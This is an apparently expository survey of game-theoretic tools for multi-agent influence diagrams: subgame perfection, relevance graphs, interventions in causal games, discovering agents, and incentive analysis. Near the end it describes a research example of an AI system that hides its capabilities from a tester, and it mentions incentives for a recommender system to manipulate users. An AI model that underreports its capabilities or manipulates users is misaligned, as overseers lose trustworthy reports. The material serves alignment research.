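In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols regardless of what it sees. Robot one would get 1 instead of 2 by slowing down, and robot two would get 4 instead of 5 by staying put. But robot two's policy includes a threat to patrol even if robot one moves slowly, which would give robot two 5 instead of the 6 it would get by staying put.

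The two smallest s-subgames contain robot two's decision, the possible breakage and robot two's payoff, with robot one's speed fixed at quick in one and slow in the other. In the slow one, patrolling is not optimal, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only if robot one moves quickly. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it may choose either.

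The stricter concept of trembling hand perfect equilibrium breaks this tie by requiring each agent's policy to remain a sensible choice when the others make occasional mistakes. Robot one gains if robot two sometimes forgets to patrol after a quick move, and loses if robot two sometimes patrols after a slow one, so robot one should move quickly.

### More subgames than the tree

Every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the corresponding MAID, but a MAID can also have s-subgames with no counterpart in the tree. Hammond and colleagues show this with a job market in which the firm cares only about whether a worker has a degree, not about temperament.

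The tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game, because any smaller subtree would split one of the firm's information sets. In the MAID, temperament no longer has an arrow into the firm's payoff. The firm needs to know only the worker's education, which it sees, so its decision and payoff form a part of the game that can be solved separately. Hammond and colleagues find three such parts smaller than the whole game, each with two s-subgames.

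The additional s-subgames can expose more empty threats. Suppose that this firm profits from hiring graduates and loses money on hiring anyone else, but its policy is to reject all applicants. Workers then have no reason to study. With no graduates to hire, the firm loses nothing by rejecting everyone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect in the tree, where the only subgame is the whole game, but not in the MAID, because the firm would do better by hiring in the s-subgame that fixes education at "university".

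S-subgames can also save computing time. Hammond and colleagues timed how long it took to solve a family of games in which all agents simultaneously place a coin heads or tails up. One agent gets 1 if every coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The rest play matching pennies in pairs, where one partner wins if their two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each member of a pair chooses heads half the time.

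The tree has no smaller subgames, so a solver has to deal with all the agents together. In the MAID, each pair is an s-subgame, and once the pairs are solved, the remaining agent's best choice is heads. Hammond and colleagues ran the test with one to nine agents and averaged seven runs. At nine agents, finding an equilibrium was three orders of magnitude faster from the MAID than from the tree. This family of games is close to ideal for the method, since no pair's best choices depend on what the other agents do. When neither the MAID nor the tree has smaller subgames, Hammond and colleagues expect the times to be similar.

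### A game with no subgame perfect equilibrium

A mixed policy can undermine the independence that s-subgames depend on. To show this, Fox adds two agents to the game in which agent 1 forgets its first choice. Agent 3 chooses between "true" and "false" and prefers "true". A signal then shows agent 1's choice at A, correctly if agent 3 chose "true" and reversed if it chose "false". Agent 4 sees the signal but not agent 3's choice, and gets a payoff of 1 for correctly guessing agent 1's choice at B.

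In the MAID, A and B have no common cause, so a signal about A carries no information about B. Agent 3's decision is therefore not s-reachable from agent 4's, and some s-subgames leave it out. One of these fixes agent 3's decision at "true" and another fixes it at "false", and agent 4's decision rule has to be optimal in both.

The original game between agents 1 and 2 has only the mixed equilibrium, in which A and B always agree. Agent 4 should then repeat the signal if agent 3 chose "true" and say the opposite if agent 3 chose "false". Agent 4 cannot see agent 3's choice, so no rule is optimal in both s-subgames, and the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium even in mixed policies. It does have a Nash equilibrium, in which agent 3 always chooses "true" and agent 4 repeats the signal.

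The trouble comes from agent 1's coin toss, a common cause of A and B that is missing from the diagram. Adding it opens a path from a dummy parent M of agent 3's decision:

M → agent 3's decision → signal ← A ← coin → B → agent 4's payoff.

The signal is a collider that agent 4 observes, so the path is active and agent 3's decision is relevant to agent 4's. A missing arrow in the relevance graph therefore guarantees irrelevance only if agents do not coordinate their choices through randomness that the MAID leaves out.

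## Relevance in causal games and the study of agents

Koller and Milch used the relevance graph to solve a given game. Hammond and colleagues (2023) use it to work out which agents may change their behaviour when someone alters the game, for instance by subsidising degrees or hiding them from the firm. To do this, they add the agents' decision rules and the game's probabilities to the diagram as variables.

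### Mechanism variables

The test for s-reachability attaches a dummy parent to one variable at a time. A mechanised graph gives every variable a permanent parent of this kind, called its mechanism variable. The value of the mechanism variable is the decision rule for a decision, the probability distribution for a chance variable, and the payoff table for a utility variable. The job market's mechanised graph therefore has ten nodes, which are the original five and their mechanism variables (the worker's rule, the firm's rule, the share of hard workers and the two payoff tables).

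An arrow from a mechanism variable into a decision rule means that the agent choosing the rule may take that variable into account. Under s-relevance, arrows run into the worker's rule from the firm's rule and the worker's own payoffs, and into the firm's rule from the worker's rule, the firm's payoffs and the share of hard workers. The two rules therefore form a cycle. A mechanised graph can have cycles among its mechanism variables but not among the original variables.

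No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule can decide whether to study without knowing the firm's payoffs. Those payoffs can still affect the worker indirectly, through the hiring rule. For example, in the earlier variant where the firm profits even from lazy workers, it hires everybody, so nobody has a reason to study.

### Rationality relations

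The arrows show what an agent may take into account. Hammond and colleagues use a rationality relation to describe how it chooses. The relation specifies which rules the agent might pick for each setting of the other mechanism variables. It can permit several rules, since an agent may be indifferent between them. Under the best-response relation, an agent may pick any rule that maximises its expected utility given everyone else's rules. If each agent has only one decision, the policy profiles that satisfy this relation for every agent are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe agents who settle for a nearly optimal rule or choose at random.

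R-relevance depends on the set of relations, R, that the modeller assumes. A mechanism variable is R-relevant to a decision rule if changing that variable alone can change which rules the relation permits. The similar-looking term "r-reachability", in the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues, is narrower. It extends Koller and Milch's original test to chance and utility variables but does not allow for other assumptions about how agents choose.

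### Two tests compared

The difference between s-relevance and best-response relevance comes from the formula for expected utility. The part that a rule π at decision D can affect is

EU(π) = Σ P(pa) · π(d | pa) · E[U | d, pa],

where the sum runs over the decision contexts pa, the options d and the owner's utility variables U downstream of D. Apart from the rule itself, the formula contains the average payoff from each option in each context, E[U | d, pa], and the probability of each context, P(pa).

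A variable passes the test for s-relevance if its mechanism can affect the average payoffs. It passes the test for best-response relevance if its mechanism can affect either the average payoffs or the probabilities of the contexts. In the graph, the second possibility arises when D's owner observes the variable or something downstream of it. (D must also have one of its owner's utility variables downstream, since otherwise every rule is equally good.)

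The probability of a context is only a weight, so as long as it is positive, it does not affect which option is best there. If it is zero, any instruction for that context is optimal. Changing these probabilities therefore matters only when it makes an impossible context possible or a possible one impossible. Fox uses this in his proof that the best-response test is complete. He constructs a game in which a bad instruction does no harm because its context never occurs, then changes one distribution so that it does.

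The share of hard workers in the job market illustrates the difference. Suppose the firm hires graduates with probability g and non-graduates with probability n. A degree raises a worker's expected payoff from the job by 5(g − n), so a hard worker should study if g − n is above 1/5, and a lazy one if it is above 2/5. Neither condition depends on the share of hard workers, which is not s-relevant to the worker's rule because workers know their own temperament.

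The distribution of temperament is, however, best-response relevant. If the firm hires only graduates and half of all workers are lazy, the worker's only best response is to study regardless of temperament. If all workers are hard-working, "study only if hard-working" is also a best response, because the instruction for lazy workers never applies. Raising the share of lazy workers from 1/2 to 2/3 would not change the set of best responses, since both types would still exist.

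Best-response relevance also restores the arrow that the zero-probability clause removed from the taxi game, because the first taxi's rule determines which situations the second taxi can face, and so which of the second taxi's mistakes are harmless. Hammond and colleagues associate s-relevance with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires sensible choices even in situations that never arise. Best-response relevance corresponds to Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require sensible choices in those situations.

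### Changing the game before or after agents choose

The arrows in an ordinary MAID only have to fit the probabilities. In a causal game, they also have to represent causes, so forcing a variable to take some value can affect only what lies downstream of it, whatever rules the agents use. Causal games can therefore distinguish between learning that a worker has a degree and forcing the worker to get one. Hammond and colleagues calculate that a worker known to have a degree has an expected payoff of 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. Observing the degree rules out the equilibria in which nobody studies, and may also be evidence of hard work. Forcing the worker to get a degree doesn't rule out those equilibria and isn't evidence of hard work.

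An intervention is a change to the game from outside. If it comes after the agents have chosen their rules, it acts on the original variables and leaves the rules unchanged. If it comes before, it acts on the mechanism variables, and the agents know about it when they choose. Its effects can then spread along the arrows of the relevance graph to any rule downstream. "Before" and "after" refer to what the agents know when they choose their rules, not to the order of moves in the game.

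The following calculation uses the job market's payoffs and starts from an equilibrium in which nobody studies and the firm hires only non-graduates. Everybody then has to study.

| Situation | Worker's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium | 5 | 0.5 |
| Forced study, firm's rule fixed | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Forced study, firm adapts | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If the firm's rule stays fixed, the firm rejects every graduate. Hard workers get −1 and lazy ones −2, an average of −1.5. If the firm knows about the change in advance, it can work out that half of graduates are now hard-working, which is above the 1/3 threshold for hiring them. Hard workers then get 4 and lazy ones 3, an average of 3.5.

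The firm's rule is downstream of the worker's, so the intervention could change it, but didn't have to. There are other equilibria in which nobody studies, and they differ in how the firm would treat a graduate who applied. If it would have hired any graduate, its rule remains optimal when everybody is forced to study, and the worker gets 3.5 whether or not the firm can adapt. If it would have hired a graduate with probability q, the worker gets 5q − 1.5 under the fixed rule. Hammond and colleagues give only −1.5 and 3.5 as results of forced study under a fixed rule, but every value in between is also possible.

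A missing path in the s-relevance graph rules out an effect. In Tree Killer, changing how much Alice values her view can alter her rules for the poison and the patio, but it cannot alter which rules are optimal for Bob, because no path leads from Alice's payoff to his rule.

We need a further assumption to answer questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a worker who randomises happened not to study, and we ask how the firm would have treated that worker under a different rule. The rationality relations determine the probabilities of the agents' choices, but infinitely many processes could produce those probabilities, and the answer may depend on which process the agent uses. Hammond and colleagues propose treating an agent's random choices as independent across rules and across contexts, unless the modeller has information to the contrary.

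### Changes that only some agents know about

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, consider interventions that only some agents know about. For example, a worker might have another job offer unknown to the firm, while the firm has a hiring quota it keeps from the worker. They prove that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing one of the original variables, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. Their algorithm arranges these operations in stages. At each stage, it finds a rational outcome, fixes the decision rules of the agents who will learn of no further changes, and then makes the next change.

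One example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners serve two years each if both defect and one year each if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Someone then changes the game so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Bob still defects. Alice sees two equilibria, and if she picks between them at random, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. The example depends on Alice choosing at random, because cooperating never gives her a shorter sentence than defecting, even in the changed game.

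An intervention can also remove arrows from the relevance graph. If everybody has to study, a degree no longer depends on the worker's rule or temperament. Mishra and colleagues show that the firm then has no reason to consider that rule. Hiding degrees from the firm has the same effect on the graph. With the original payoffs, a firm that can't see degrees would hire everybody, so nobody would study.

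### Finding agents by experiment

Hammond and colleagues start with a game and work out how its agents would respond to changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction, inferring which parts of a system are agents from how the system responds to changes. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

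In the simplest example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. It would also change direction if the ice usually carried it the wrong way. Its behaviour therefore depends on the mechanisms for both its position and the cheese's location. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

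Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. The first draws a mechanised causal graph from experiments that vary one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. The second identifies the decisions and utilities from that graph and draws the game. The third converts a game back into a mechanised causal graph, using s-reachability to decide which arrows to draw into each decision rule.

In an ordinary game, an arrow in the relevance graph only permits dependence. Kenton and colleagues prove a stronger result: under their assumptions, experiments find an arrow exactly where s-reachability predicts one. This works because the experimenter can change the probabilities and payoffs at will, and so can create a case in which the dependence shows up. They make five assumptions:

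- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every change to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

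The first assumption fails in the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The robot learns about these preferences from the human's actions, and both receive the same payoff. Kenton and colleagues believe their method produces the right mechanised graph for this game, but the method then classifies the human and the robot as a single agent because they share a utility.

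The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes and what counts as the system. If the modeller leaves out a utility variable, the method labels its parents as utilities instead. A policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by this definition, because it usually stays the same after training even if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

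### Incentive analysis

Incentive analysis uses these diagrams to find out what an agent has reason to observe, respond to or control. The test for observations in *Agent Incentives* (2021) closely resembles s-reachability. An observation can be useful at a decision if an active path connects it to one of the agent's downstream payoffs, given the decision and everything else the agent observes there. Otherwise, the agent can ignore it.

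According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), if the decision rule at D' is added to the diagram as a parent of D', then D' is strategically relevant to D when D's owner has an incentive to observe that rule. The firm, for example, would benefit from knowing how workers decide whether to study.

A simplified assistance game shows both tests at work. Suppose the human knows which of two meals they want and points at one, and the robot sees the gesture and cooks a meal. Their shared payoff depends only on the human's preference and the meal. The path

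gesture ← preference → payoff

is active, so the robot has reason to watch the gesture. It also needs to know the human's rule for pointing, just as the firm needs to know the worker's rule to interpret a degree. If the robot could see the preference directly, that would block the path, and the robot could ignore both the gesture and the rule behind it.

Milch and Koller proved their result about ignorable observations for games with several agents, but other results in incentive analysis have been proved for narrower cases. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves a criterion for when an agent has reason to respond to a variable, but only for one agent making one decision. The criterion for control, which has the same restriction, is that the agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path leads from its decision through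 that variable to its payoff. Having several decisions causes difficulties even with a single agent. As its title suggests, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) was still only a step towards a full test for observations in some of these cases.

The single-decision criterion can still be useful for a long sequence of actions if each action has its own diagram. *MONA* (2025) applies it this way to a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards that its action can affect, while a learner trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate state and the rewards that depend on it.

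Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The first concerns a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks a user model predicts, not for actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded from the diagram that such a system has no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. But if developers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model is trained this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if nothing affects the mechanisms of the chance and utility variables.

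Their other example is an actor–critic system, in which an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic that tries to predict rewards. A diagram with the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, because it ignores the actor's use of the critic's predictions to obtain reward. A correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion for control does not apply. Kenton and colleagues say that the field would need a new concept of incentives to capture the influence that the actor and critic exert together.

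### Agents who disagree about the game

In a mechanised game, every agent knows the true probabilities and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a common-prior assumption and leave it to others to relax. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* drops the assumption by giving each agent its own beliefs about which MAID is being played and about what the other agents believe.

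In its main example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see the system's true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if it is honest. The system wrongly believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, that the human can see only its report, and that the human wants to deploy it only if its capabilities are low. Honest reporting is an equilibrium policy for the system in the game as the human understands it, but the system believes it is in a game where always reporting low capabilities is an equilibrium policy. A highly capable system may therefore hide its capabilities and never be deployed, an outcome that is not an equilibrium of either game.

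S-reachability gives the two games different relevance graphs. In the true game, the human sees the capabilities as well as the report, so the human does not need to know the system's reporting rule. In the game the system imagines, the human has to infer the capabilities from the report and therefore needs to know that rule. The system is wrong about both the payoffs and which decisions depend on which.

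Nash equilibria still exist in this framework, but the paper argues that they are often unrealistic when agents have inconsistent beliefs. It proposes limiting how many levels of beliefs about beliefs the agents consider. A solver then starts at the deepest level and works upwards, giving each agent a best response to the behaviour it expects from the others. Each agent's model of the game is a MAID with its own relevance graph, but the framework has no single relevance graph for the whole situation.
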